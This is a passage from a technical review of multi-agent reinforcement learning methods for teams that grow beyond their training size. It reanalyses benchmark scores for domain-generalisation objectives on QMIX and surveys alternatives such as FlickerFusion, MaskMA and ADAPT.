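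| Guard | Stay close to moving targets without touching them | Minus each target's distance to its nearest agents, and −5 for a collision | 200 | 4 × 4 |
| Adversary | Stay near the targets and lure adversaries towards decoys | Each target's distance to its nearest adversary, minus its distance to its nearest agent | 150 | 2.6 × 2.6 |
| Hunt | Close in on adversaries that run away | Minus the average distance from adversaries to their nearest agents, and from agents to their nearest adversaries | 200 | 4 × 4 |

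Spread, Repel and Hunt use the same numbers as Tag. Training starts with one to three of each type and adds one more, and both tests start with five of each. One or two more agents then enter in the test called OOD1, and one or two more targets or adversaries enter in OOD2. In Guard, training starts with one to three agents and one or two targets, and the tests start with five agents and four targets. Adversary is the game whose landmarks stay within their training range. All twelve tests are out-of-domain by the entity-count definition, and the team gets no further training before any of them.

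Koh and colleagues added the four objectives to a version of QMIX that uses an attention network. They chose this backbone because it beat QMIX with a plain feed-forward network in eleven of the twelve tests. Each method trained for 3 million steps with each of five random seeds.

The plain backbone is a fair control for the objectives. Its training episodes have random numbers of entities, so it trains on all the team sizes in the source domains pooled together. Koh and colleagues also trained every method with a random selection of entities hidden from each agent at each time step, a procedure they designed for FlickerFusion. Both the backbone and the teams trained with the four objectives therefore had some practice with incomplete observations.

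They also fixed the games, seeds and training length before running the experiments, and reported all twelve tests. Choosing tests selectively can change the result. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), reanalysed an old comparison on 14 StarCraft maps in which QMIX had beaten VDN, a method that adds up the agents' values. When they kept only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, QMIX's advantage disappeared.

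### The scores

The table gives the mean final reward over five seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation. Higher is better, so −14 beats −39.

| Test | Plain backbone | DG-MAML | S-MLDG | MLDG | Meta DotProd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, OOD1 | −190 ± 9 | −217 ± 18 | −258 ± 38 | −413 ± 47 | −368 ± 95 |
| Spread, OOD2 | −252 ± 42 | −254 ± 15 | −290 ± 33 | −611 ± 34 | −556 ± 170 |
| Repel, OOD1 | 719 ± 142 | 343 ± 438 | −1,711 ± 2,094 | −12,763 ± 214 | −12,539 ± 527 |
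| Repel, OOD2 | 927 ± 215 | 623 ± 420 | −1,212 ± 1,868 | −9,711 ± 293 | −9,366 ± 164 |
| Tag, OOD1 | −14.4 ± 9.8 | −39.2 ± 27.5 | −210.6 ± 120.5 | −2,625.9 ± 4,899.6 | −7,611.4 ± 7,279.8 |
| Tag, OOD2 | −26.6 ± 10.9 | −50.8 ± 30.8 | −185.9 ± 148.8 | −2,333.2 ± 4,372.1 | −7,302.5 ± 7,436.8 |
| Guard, OOD1 | −1,252 ± 75 | −1,885 ± 187 | −2,766 ± 744 | −10,509 ± 662 | −7,507 ± 550 |
| Guard, OOD2 | −1,203 ± 138 | −1,989 ± 289 | −2,592 ± 1,014 | −9,508 ± 581 | −7,620 ± 504 |
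| Adversary, OOD1 | 34.7 ± 20.1 | 18.7 ± 34.7 | −12.7 ± 39.9 | −76.2 ± 122.3 | 82.3 ± 15.5 |
| Adversary, OOD2 | 2.1 ± 17.0 | 6.1 ± 40.6 | −134.8 ± 97.8 | −162.4 ± 201.6 | 34.4 ± 20.8 |
| Hunt, OOD1 | −305 ± 10 | −384 ± 115 | −602 ± 284 | −1,164 ± 511 | −956 ± 518 |
| Hunt, OOD2 | −348 ± 16 | −416 ± 123 | −623 ± 329 | −1,387 ± 725 | −1,088 ± 721 |

Twelve tests compared each of the four objectives with the plain backbone, for 48 comparisons in total. An objective had a higher mean than the backbone in only three of them, all in Adversary. In the other five games, the backbone always did best, followed by DG-MAML and then S-MLDG, with MLDG and Meta DotProd at the bottom.

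The totals depend on episode length and the number of entities, so they are easier to interpret as average distances. Spread OOD1 has five targets and 100 steps, so the backbone's −190 means that a target was on average 0.38 units from its nearest agent. The distance was 0.43 for DG-MAML, 0.52 for S-MLDG and 0.83 for MLDG. Five agents placed at random in the square would leave a target roughly half a unit from its nearest agent, so MLDG's team covered the targets less well than random placement would. In Hunt OOD1, the average distance between an entity and its nearest opponent was about 0.8 units for the backbone and 2.9 for MLDG, in a square 4 units wide.

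The conversion also explains why the backbone scored higher in Repel OOD2 than in OOD1. The backbone kept each adversary about one unit away in both tests, but OOD2 has more adversaries to count, so the higher score does not mean that the test was easier.

DG-MAML's results are much less worrying than the others. Its mean was below the backbone's in eleven tests, but in most of them the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. The clear exception is Guard, where its losses were 51% and 65% larger than the backbone's. The eleven results are also not fully independent, because OOD1 and OOD2 use the same training games and a seed that trained badly probably did badly in both. The evidence suggests that DG-MAML did moderate harm in Guard and helped little anywhere. The harm from S-MLDG is clearer, since its mean was below the backbone's in every test, often by several times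 the backbone's standard deviation.

### Teams that left the play area

A score of −12,763 in Repel is strange, because most of the reward in that game is positive. At each step the team receives

$$R = -\sum_{a \text{ outside}} \min\left(25, \, 5^{m_a - 2}\right) + \sum_{v} \min_{a} d(a, v),$$

where $a$ runs over the agents, $v$ runs over the adversaries, and $m_a$ is the larger of an agent's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. The second sum adds up each adversary's distance to its nearest agent. Koh and colleagues measure distance between the edges of two entities, so it drops below zero only when they overlap, and then only slightly. If every agent stays inside the play area, the first sum is zero. A team that did nothing but stay inside would therefore finish with a score of about zero or better, even if the adversaries caught it at once.

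Only the first sum, the penalty for leaving the play area, can produce large losses. The area extends 2.5 units from the centre in each direction. An agent just past the edge loses $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2 points per step. At 3 units from the centre it loses 5, and at 4 units it loses the maximum of 25. Averaged over 150 steps, −12,763 is a loss of 85 points per step. Since one agent can lose at most 25, an average of at least 3.4 agents must have been outside. The test starts with five agents, all inside, so at least four must have been outside at once for part of the episode.

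The same arithmetic settles two unclear points in the paper. The text describes the total boundary penalty as capped at 25, but this cap must apply to each agent separately, as in the formula, because with a team-wide cap no episode could score much below −3,750. The paper also describes coordinates as constrained to the play area, but agents must be able to leave it for these scores to be possible.

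The cap may also make recovery harder. The penalty stops growing beyond 4 units from the centre, so an agent already past that point incurs no extra penalty for going further, and the distance term may even reward it for doing so. Turning back reduces the penalty only once the agent is within 4 units again.

Meta DotProd's scores in Repel are almost the same as MLDG's, so its agents must have left too. S-MLDG's mean of −1,711 implies that its agents also left in at least some runs. Other methods also scored poorly in Repel. UPDeT and ODIS, two MARL methods designed for teams of varying size, averaged −2,645 and −3,533 in OOD1, though both scores are far above −12,000.

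MLDG's agents probably left the play area in Guard too, although that game has no boundary penalty. In OOD1 the reward subtracts eight distances, from each of four targets to its two nearest agents. MLDG lost 52.5 points per step. If all of that loss came from distance, the average distance was 6.6 units, but the diagonal of the play area is only 5.7. Collisions could account for part of the loss, since each subtracts 5 points, but an agent that touches a target is also close to it. By the same calculation, the backbone's average distance was at most 0.8 units.

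### One failed run or five

The mean over five seeds can be the same whether all five runs were bad or four were decent and one was disastrous. Gorsane and colleagues warn that outliers dominate the mean and recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the extremes. Koh and colleagues report both, so readers can tell these cases apart.

MLDG failed completely in all five Repel OOD1 runs. Its mean and interquartile mean are both close to −12,700. With five results, none can lie further from the mean than twice the standard deviation, which is about 430 points here, so every run scored below −12,300. MLDG in Guard and Meta DotProd in both Repel and Guard also have standard deviations that are small compared with their means, so every seed failed there too.

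Tag is different. MLDG's mean in OOD1 is −2,626, but its interquartile mean is only −193. The individual results can be worked out approximately:

1. Five runs with a mean of −2,626 add up to about −13,130.
2. With five runs, the interquartile mean normally drops the best and the worst. The middle three then add up to 3 × −193 = −579.
3. The best and the worst run together account for the remaining −12,550.
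4. No run can score above zero in Tag, and the best run can't be worse than the average of the middle three. The best run therefore scored between −193 and 0, and the worst between about −12,550 and −12,360.

One of the five seeds collapsed. One run at −12,425 and four near −176 would give a standard deviation of 4,900, almost exactly the published figure. The mean and spread in Tag OOD2 fit the same pattern, with one run near −11,000, probably from the same trained network.

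The failed team in Tag very likely left the play area, though the scoring formula doesn't prove it, because agents also lose points for contacts with adversaries. A score of −12,400 over 200 steps is a loss of 62 points per step. At 2 points per contact, losing that many through contacts alone would take 31 contacts at every step. There are only 25 to 35 possible pairs of agent and adversary, so nearly every agent would have to touch nearly every adversary throughout the episode. Three agents far outside the area would be enough to lose the same amount.

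The other four seeds also did badly. MLDG's interquartile mean of −193 is a loss about 13 times the backbone's mean loss of 14.4. If contacts caused all of the loss, MLDG's typical team had nearly 100 contacts per episode and the backbone's had seven. The interquartile mean better represents an ordinary MLDG run in Tag, but even by that measure MLDG did much worse than the control.

The outlier still matters to anyone deploying a team, because one collapse in five runs is a serious risk. Five runs are too few to estimate that risk well, so a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from under 1% to about 70%. Meta DotProd's runs in Tag also differed greatly, with a spread almost as large as their mean, but those two figures alone don't determine how many runs collapsed.

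### The exception in Adversary

Meta DotProd had the highest mean of all 13 methods in both Adversary tests, ahead of FlickerFusion and the backbone. In this game, the adversaries head for the landmark closest to any agent, and they can't tell targets from decoys. A good team keeps some agents near the targets while another draws the adversaries to a decoy.

In OOD1, Meta DotProd led the backbone by 47.6 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. In OOD2, it led by 32.3 points, about two and a half standard errors. The OOD1 lead is the most favourable of 48 comparisons, so it is less convincing than it would be if Adversary were the only test, though the OOD2 result is consistent with it.

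Koh and colleagues consider this success practically meaningless because the same method was so unreliable in the other games. That is a reasonable view for anyone choosing a method. But the result does show that their version of Meta DotProd could train a good team, which rules out a coding error that ruined training in every game.

It is unclear why Adversary suits Meta DotProd. Adversary is the only game where some types of entity stay within their training range. It also has no boundary penalty, so a team can't suffer the kind of loss seen in Repel. But the training settings also differed, so the game itself may not be the reason. The learning rate for the attention backbone was 0.0005 in Adversary and 0.0003 in the other five games. Exploration, the share of actions that agents choose at random during training, also fell more slowly in Adversary than in most of the other games.

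The paper's listed observation for Adversary contains agents and adversaries but no landmarks, although it has codes for all four types of entity. This is probably a mistake, since the agents are supposed to observe the full state. If the landmarks really were missing, the agents would have to find the targets without seeing them, and good scores would have to be interpreted quite differently.

### Settings that the paper leaves out

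Koh and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget on each benchmark. They list the settings common to all methods, such as batch size and learning rate, and the special settings of three rival MARL methods. For the four domain-generalisation objectives, however, the paper does not give:

- the size of the inner step, or the weight on the held-out loss;
- how the training episodes were divided into source domains;
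- whether the updates included second derivatives.

Each of these could change the result. A training episode in Tag can start with any of nine combinations of agent and adversary numbers, which would make natural domains. But QMIX learns from random batches of stored play, and if the objectives split those batches in two, MLDG would never train agents for a change of domain. It is also unclear whether Meta DotProd's two batches come from different domains, because its original version draws both from a single dataset.

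The results suggest that such details matter a great deal. With a held-out weight of 1, the same domains and the same inner step, MLDG and DG-MAML would be essentially the same algorithm. But in Repel OOD1, DG-MAML scored 343 and MLDG scored −12,763, with the same backbone and the same amount of training. The difference must come from the settings, the way each version samples its batches, or a mistake in the code. MLDG's score is therefore evidence about only one unspecified version of MLDG. It doesn't show that the objective always ruins a team's policy, and DG-MAML's much higher score is a reason to doubt that it does.

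Unreported details have caused confusion in this field before. Gorsane and colleagues collected published results for QMIX on one StarCraft map and found that the results still differed after matching the game version, the training time and every other detail the papers reported. They recommend that researchers publish their code, all hyperparameters and the tuning procedure. Koh and colleagues released their code and trained models, so readers who want to rely on the four scores can look there for the missing settings.

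The paper's main results cover only the out-of-domain tests. Without scores on the training range, readers cannot tell whether MLDG's agents learned to stay inside the play area with four agents but failed to do so with five, or never learned it. If they never learned it, the problem would be in training, and the result would reveal little about generalisation. If the released models include the MLDG teams, running them on games with one to four agents would answer the question without new training.

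Exploration in Tag is a smaller concern. The schedule lowers the share of random actions from 100% to 30% over 4 million steps, but training stopped after 3 million. If the decline was linear, agents were still choosing almost half their actions at random when training ended. All the methods shared this schedule and the backbone performed well with it, so the schedule alone can't explain the collapse, though it might make an unstable method worse.

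The benchmark also covers a narrow set of conditions. Koh and colleagues tested the objectives with only one value-based backbone, so the results may not carry over to policy-gradient methods. The games are small, with five actions and a fully observed state. Every test adds more entities of familiar types, and none changes the agents' abilities, introduces an unfamiliar partner or alters the rules of movement. Such changes would be closer to the cart-pole tests in which MLDG originally did well. Koh and colleagues conclude that naive use of such objectives is "ill-advised for MARL". Their evidence supports that advice for growing teams trained with QMIX, but they did not test the other changes that a team may meet.

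A limited search in December 2026 found no replication of this test and no later multi-agent test of the four objectives. Research on changing team sizes continues with other methods. For example, *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) redesigns the observations so that their size does not depend on the number of agents. A trained policy can then control a larger or smaller team immediately, or be trained further.

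## Explanations for the failures and methods that did better

Koh and colleagues suggest that MLDG and its relatives scored poorly because these objectives "were not created with MARL tasks in mind". This explanation doesn't identify which feature of MARL causes the trouble. Five more specific causes seem plausible given how the objectives and QMIX work, but all five are inferences that Koh and colleagues did not test separately.

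### Five possible causes

The source domains may differ too little from one another. If each of Tag's training team sizes, from one to four, is a domain and MLDG holds out two at random, only one of the six possible splits has both held-out teams larger than both teams in the inner step. Most rounds therefore don't train purely for the increase in team size that the tests require. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, list a lack of varied training tasks and a distant test domain among the main difficulties for this family of methods. Small differences between the training domains could explain why MLDG didn't help, but not why it did so much harm, because the plain backbone trained on the same team sizes and performed far better.

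Noisy gradients may also explain the failures, because QMIX's targets are bootstrapped and MLDG rewards agreement between two gradients, measured by their dot product. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, the true gradients each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.3. If the independent error in each gradient has a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter, the estimated dot product has a standard deviation of about 1, over three times the true value.

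All five MLDG runs failed in Repel and Guard, whereas noise alone would more likely have made MLDG unreliable. Bootstrapping, however, can also produce a systematic error. If an update makes the network overestimate values, the next copy of the target network will contain the overestimates too, and they can keep growing. Logging the average joint value during training would make this visible, because the estimates would rise above any return the team could earn.

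A third possibility is that the held-out loss didn't measure how well the trial policy played. MLDG requires new episodes played with the trial parameters, whereas QMIX learns from a buffer of old ones. The listed buffer size is 5,000, presumably in episodes, which in Repel is a quarter of the training run. If the held-out batch came from this buffer, its loss measured how well the trial network predicted the value of old play. A trial policy that led agents out of the play area could still have a low loss. However, DG-MAML had the same backbone and scored much closer to the plain team, so old data can't be the whole explanation.

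The inner step may also have been too large for the mixing network. Take the simplest possible mixer, where one agent's value $Q$ is multiplied by a weight $w$ to give $Q_{tot} = wQ$. With target $y$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wQ - y)^2$ and the error is $e = wQ - y$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ on both $w$ and $Q$ changes the joint value by approximately

$$-\alpha \, (w^2 + Q^2) \, e.$$

Under this approximation, the error grows when $\alpha(w^2 + Q^2)$ exceeds 2. With $w = 1$ and $Q = 10$, the largest safe step is about 0.02. With $Q = 100$ it is about 0.0002, and nearly all of the change comes from the mixing weight, whose gradient is proportional to $Q$. An inner step of 0.9, which Li and colleagues used on one image benchmark, would be far too large. Ordinary QMIX training usually relies on an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, but MLDG's inner step is a plain gradient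 step. This explanation loosely fits the results, since MLDG did the most consistent harm in Repel and Guard, where total rewards are large, but those games differ from the others in many ways.

Finally, the hyperparameter search may have tried too few settings. Koh and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, but MLDG adds an inner step size, a held-out weight and a rule for splitting the domains to the settings that QMIX needs. With an inner step size of zero, MLDG becomes pooled training with a different weight on the held-out domains, so a thorough search should find a setting that does roughly as well as the QMIX backbone. Scores as low as those in Repel suggest that the search did not try such settings or failed to pick them, or that the code contains a mistake.

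Each cause implies a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Source domains rehearse only small changes | Always hold out the largest teams, and compare with random splits of the same games | Better scores on larger test teams |
| Noisy or unstable value estimates | Use larger batches, and replace bootstrapped targets with the returns that teams actually earned | A smaller gap to the backbone |
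| Old data in the held-out loss | Play new held-out episodes with the trial parameters | Fewer teams leave the play area |
| One step size for all networks | Freeze the mixing network during the inner step, or give it a smaller step | No collapse in Repel or Guard |
| Too little tuning | Search many settings for each method, including very small inner steps | At least one setting matches the backbone |

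The easiest first test is a run with the inner step size set to zero. If that team still leaves the play area, the inner step is not the cause, and the problem is probably in the code or in how it samples and weights the batches.

### The same objective on images

MLDG has also failed to improve on pooled training outside team settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of tests for domain generalisation on images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote it, suspected that many published gains came from differences in networks, data and tuning. Their first version compared nine algorithms, including MLDG, on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

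In the version published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to 14 algorithms and 58,000 networks. No algorithm beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Pooled training scored 77.5% on VLCS, 85.5% on PACS and 66.5% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. With the same rule for choosing settings, MLDG scored 77.2%, 84.9% and 66.8%, according to *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023).

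Part of the reason was that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a better network, ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18 in Li and colleagues' tests. With this network and standard image augmentation, pooled training scored over six points higher on PACS. They also note that most of the algorithms can match pooled training because certain settings make them behave like it. For the same reason, a well-tuned MLDG team should not fall far behind its backbone.

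DomainBed also showed that results depend heavily on how researchers choose settings. They can pick the settings that score best on unused examples from the training domains, or they can leave out one source domain at a time, train on the rest and test on the one left out. The second method follows the same logic as MLDG but gave worse results across several datasets and algorithms. Choosing settings with examples from the test domain raised pooled training's score by 2.3 points, more than any algorithm gained over pooled training. A method could therefore look better in a team benchmark just because its designers chose its settings on the test games.

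Later work mostly supports the finding. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved pooled training by over 5% on five datasets with ResNet-50 by tuning settings that earlier studies had neglected, such as training length and starting weights. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark of models that combine several kinds of input, calls the DomainBed result pivotal.

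Two papers partly challenge DomainBed's findings. *Risk Distribution Matching* reports that its own method gains an average of 1.5% over pooled training, slightly more than DomainBed found for any algorithm. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's use of pretrained networks and a single test domain could leak information about the test. Neither paper defends MLDG, which averaged 63.6% over the five datasets in *Risk Distribution Matching*.

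MLDG finished within a point of pooled training on all three image datasets above, so the image results do not explain the size of the losses in Koh and colleagues' games. Galstyan (2022) reports in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most methods of this kind beat pooled training on toy problems, such as recognising coloured digits. MPEv2's games are also small and simple, so their simplicity is unlikely to have caused the failure.

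*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests, from image research, that an extra objective can raise the ordinary training loss, which hurts performance on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. It proposes pursuing the extra objective only where doing so doesn't raise the training loss. The same hypothesis might apply to teams. If MLDG's extra objective raised the training loss in Repel, its agents would also play badly in games with one to four agents.

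Testing MLDG with a single agent would show whether its collapse depends on having teammates. In a version of Tag with one agent and a growing number of adversaries, the agent would still learn from bootstrapped values and stored play, but without teammates. If MLDG collapsed there too, the cause would lie in value learning or the implementation. If it collapsed only with several agents, the mixing network and the teammates' simultaneous updates would be more likely causes. MLDG helped a single agent in cart-pole, but that result doesn't settle the question because the test changed the physics and optimised returns directly.

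### Hiding entities from the agents

FlickerFusion, the method that Koh and colleagues designed, leaves the training objective alone and changes what the agents observe. During training:

1. Each episode starts with a random number of entities of each type, within the training range.
2. At every time step, the algorithm draws a random number of entities to hide, and each agent loses sight of its own random selection.
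3. The agents act on what remains, and QMIX trains on the stored episodes as usual.

In the test, the number hidden is no longer random. If a type has $N_{\text{test}}$ entities present and the training maximum was $N_{\text{train}}$, each agent hides

$$\max(0, \, N_{\text{test}} - N_{\text{train}})$$

entities of that type. In Tag, with a training maximum of four, an agent that faces five agents and five adversaries hides one of each. Its input then has 53 numbers, the same as in the largest training games. If two more agents enter, it hides three agents and one adversary.

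Each agent draws a new selection at every time step. It has a 1 in 5 chance of missing any given adversary at one step, but only a 1 in 125 chance of missing it three steps in a row. The agents' networks are recurrent, so they can remember an entity that has just disappeared from view. Different agents also miss different entities, so with five agents and five adversaries, the chance that the whole team overlooks the same adversary at any one step is only 1 in 625.

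Koh and colleagues prove a bound on how unevenly these gaps fall across the team. For a type with $N$ entities, of which each of $n$ agents hides $\Delta$, add up the differences between the share of agents missing each entity and the average share, $\Delta/N$. The expected total is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta (N - \Delta)}{n}}.$$

They describe the unevenness as small, but with five agents and one of five adversaries hidden, the bound on it is 0.89, which is large given that the shares add up to only 1. The exact figure is about 0.66, which is still considerable. The gaps become more even in larger teams, but in a team of five the redrawing over time probably matters more.

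The table shows mean rewards over five seeds; higher is better. The last column comes from an ablation in which agents hid a random number of entities during the test, regardless of how many were present in training.

| Test | Attention backbone | Attention with FlickerFusion | Feed-forward with FlickerFusion | Feed-forward, random number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, OOD1 | −190 | −198 | −184 | −196 |
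| Spread, OOD2 | −252 | −230 | −209 | −222 |
| Repel, OOD1 | 719 | 846 | 906 | 578 |
| Repel, OOD2 | 927 | 1,070 | 1,189 | 1,046 |
| Tag, OOD1 | −14.4 | −2.1 | −18.8 | −204.9 |
| Tag, OOD2 | −26.6 | −9.4 | −33.7 | −427.9 |
| Guard, OOD1 | −1,252 | −1,258 | −1,127 | −1,448 |
| Guard, OOD2 | −1,203 | −1,160 | −963 | −1,185 |
| Adversary, OOD1 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 43.7 |
| Adversary, OOD2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
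| Hunt, OOD1 | −305 | −297 | −279 | −286 |
| Hunt, OOD2 | −348 | −338 | −305 | −325 |

One of the two versions of FlickerFusion ranked first in 10 of the 12 tests, and both exceptions were in Adversary. Adding FlickerFusion to a network improved its results in 22 of 24 comparisons, and both exceptions involved the attention network. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between seeds. The clearest are in Tag with the attention network and in Repel with the feed-forward network, which scored only 380 in OOD1 without FlickerFusion.

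The ablation supports the idea that the improvement comes from restoring the familiar input size. The feed-forward network did better in all 12 tests when agents hid exactly the surplus entities, and the difference was very large in Tag. This network uses untrained weights for any extra entity, so hiding too few hurts performance. The attention network has no such weights, and hiding the exact number made little difference to it, with slightly worse results in four tests.

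Every rival method also trained with random hiding, so the comparison with the backbone mostly measures the effect of hiding entities during testing. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because FlickerFusion had its own network sizes. In Repel, its attention version had a recurrent layer of 512 units, against 64 for the backbone. Koh and colleagues report no meaningful relationship between network size and performance. The two clearest gains don't depend on that claim, since the recurrent layers were the same size in both cases.

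FlickerFusion added 4.1% to the training time of the feed-forward network and 9.1% to that of the attention network, so a similar method could be added to most teams with little extra training time. But all the evidence comes from the people who designed both the method and the benchmark, and who also adapted and tuned the methods it was compared with.

FlickerFusion has a weakness when every entity matters. *ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism but does not include FlickerFusion in its experiments. The problem grows with the number of added entities. If a team trained with four adversaries met 20, each agent would see any given adversary, including the nearest, only a fifth of the time.

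### Imitating experts across many maps

Another approach is to give the team far more varied training and a network that can use it. *MaskMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained one transformer on recorded expert games from 11 StarCraft maps, with 10,000 or 50,000 episodes per map, then tested it on 60 other maps without further training. The network learned by imitation, so its training did not maximise a reward or use bootstrapped targets.

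Two design choices help the network cope with new teams. In training, the algorithm randomly blocks connections between units in the attention layers, so the network learns to act without information about every unit. The network also scores an action such as "attack this enemy" from the features of the attacker and the target together, so an extra enemy adds another score but no new weights.

MaskMA won 77.75% of games on the new maps when each agent acted on its own observations, while MADT, an earlier transformer, won 43.72%. Much of this gap was already present on the training maps, where they won 89.35% and 51.78%. MaskMA's win rate fell by about 12 points on the new maps, and MADT's by about eight. These drops are a rough guide because the maps differ in difficulty, but they suggest MaskMA's main advantage was learning the training maps much better. This fits the DomainBed finding that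 better performance on familiar data tends to bring better performance elsewhere.

The number of units does not necessarily make the new maps out-of-domain. One training map already pits two units against 64, and MaskMA did about as well on test maps with more than 20 units as on smaller ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested the network on changes within a familiar map, where eight marines face nine. A policy that won 41% of games by itself won 80% when MaskMA controlled half the team. When one marine stopped moving a fifth of the way through the game, the win rate fell from 87% to under 2%, while a failure four-fifths of the way through made no difference. Liu and colleagues give no score for a team trained to fight with a disabled marine, so it is unclear how much of that loss was avoidable.

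In *Graph-Conditioned Diffusion for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pimentel, Cho and colleagues (2026) also trained on recorded games, but they varied the mix of unit types and kept the team size at five. Each StarCraft scenario allows 20 teams built from three unit types. They trained on six, each with two types in a 2–3 split, and tested on the other 14. By the entity-count definition, a test team is out-of-domain if it has four or five units of one type, but not if it has two units each of two types and one of the third.

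Their method works in three stages:

1. Agents exchange messages with the teammates they can see, and a graph network turns the messages into a description of the team.
2. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plan, in the form of the observations that the agent expects next. The team description and a preference for high returns steer this process.
3. A separate network works out which action leads from the current observation to the planned one.

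Pimentel and colleagues call this meta-learning because the description adapts to each team, but the method has no inner gradient step. It beat every baseline on 10 of the 14 new teams in each of the two main scenarios. Its average improvement ranged from 7.4% to 221.4%, depending on the baseline and scenario.

Those improvements in win rate are relative, and the absolute rates were modest. In a harder version where agents could not observe unit types, the best variant won about 25% of games with new teams in both scenarios. The other variants did worse, and the worst treated all agents alike when it combined their messages. Communication also gives agents information beyond their local observations, but this can't explain the whole gain, because a centralised diffusion baseline with access to every agent's information still did worse.

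### Choosing among separately trained agents

ADAPT takes almost the opposite approach to data, with Zhang and colleagues training on a single map. Each agent learns its own value network from its own observations, without a mixing network. The network processes entities one at a time and combines them by attention, so it accepts any number of entities. An extra loss encourages the network's internal summary to change about as much as the observations do from one step to the next.

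Separate networks create a new problem when the team grows from three agents to five, because nobody has trained a network for the last two. ADAPT lets every trained network propose an action for every agent. It then picks the proposal with the highest value of an index called FINE:

$$F_t = \frac{\max_u Q_t(u)}{\max_u Q_0(u)},$$

where $Q_0$ is the network's estimate at the start of the episode and $Q_t$ its current one. Suppose one network's best value has gone from 20 to 15, and another's from 40 to 18. Their indices are 0.75 and 0.45, so the agent follows the first network even though its current value is lower. Dividing by the starting value corrects for networks that overestimate everything.

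The index assumes that values are positive. In a game with only penalties, a network whose estimate worsened from −100 to −150 would have an index of 1.5, and one whose estimate improved to −50 would have 0.5. FINE would then favour the proposal with the worse estimate. ADAPT's tests used positive rewards, but most of the games in MPEv2 would need a different index or shifted rewards.

| Trained on | Tested on | ADAPT with FINE | ADAPT with voting | UPDeT | OPT |
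|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 5 against 5 | 47.2% | 43.1% | 39.0% | 15.1% |
| 5 marines against 5 | 7 against 7 | 85.8% | 73.4% | 63.0% | 80.1% |
| 3 predators, 3 prey | 20 predators, 20 prey | 79.2% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 73.5% |
| 4 predators, 2 prey | 20 predators, 20 prey | 66.6% | 62.4% | 42.0% | 83.1% |
| 4 predators, 2 prey | 4 predators, 6 prey | 75.6% | 84.9% | 33.6% | 32.1% |

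The table gives win rates for some of the tests, all of which are out-of-domain by the entity-count definition. UPDeT and OPT are transformer methods that train centrally. UPDeT's StarCraft figures come from its original paper, so its training conditions may have differed. ADAPT did better than both in most of the tests, but OPT was clearly ahead in one of the largest games. FINE beat a simple vote among the networks in nine of the 12 predator tests.

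A flexible input is not enough by itself, since performance fell from about 99% on the three-marine map to 47% with five marines. Starting from five marines, adding two more lowered performance by only 12 points. One likely reason is that two extra marines are a larger proportional change for a team of three, although the maps may also differ in difficulty.

These win rates cannot be ranked against those of MaskMA or Pimentel and colleagues, or against the rewards in MPEv2, because the methods had different training data, maps and communication rules, and the designers of each method tested it themselves.

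### When separately chosen policies clash

Some transfer methods lose their guarantees because they are applied to a team rather than a single agent. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (August 2026), Zhao and Li study teams whose goals change after training while the game stays the same. For instance, a traffic controller might prioritise reducing queues at rush hour and reducing delays at night.

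For a single agent, successor features handle such changes without retraining. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. For each stored policy, the agent learns $\psi$, the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's value under any new weights is then $\psi \cdot w$. For example, suppose a policy will collect 10 units of traffic flow and 4 of delay, and flow has a weight of 1. The policy has a value of $10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 8$ when delay has a weight of −0.5, and 2 when that weight becomes −2. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The resulting policy is provably never worse than the best stored one.

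Several earlier methods let each agent in a team apply this rule independently. Zhao and Li prove that the team can then do worse than every policy in the library. Suppose two robots share a narrow corridor. In one stored policy, robot 1 goes through and earns 10 while robot 2 waits and earns 2. In the other, they swap roles. The team earns 12 under either policy. If each robot picks the policy that is better for itself, both enter the corridor, block each other and earn nothing. Each robot's estimate was correct only while its teammate waited, so it became wrong when the teammate also changed policy.

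This can happen even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action, because its teammates' choices still affect which situations come next. Zhao and Li show that choosing separately is safe under two conditions. The agents' best individual choices must together make up the best joint action, a property that QMIX's mixing weights enforce in training. The stored values must also remain correct after the agents recombine their policies.

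Alternatively, the whole team can switch to the same stored joint policy. This is always safe, because each agent's teammates then behave as they did when it learned its values. But it doesn't work for a task that gives agents different goals, unless a stored policy suits that combination of goals.

Zhao and Li tested both rules with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid. In one version the agents seek resources in the same region, and a setting controls how likely they are to collide when they aim for the same cell. The table gives average team returns over three evaluation seeds.

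| Chance of collision | Agents choose separately | Whole team switches together | Learned combination (MA-USFA) | Retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 31.36 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 31.15 | 30.71 | 30.67 |
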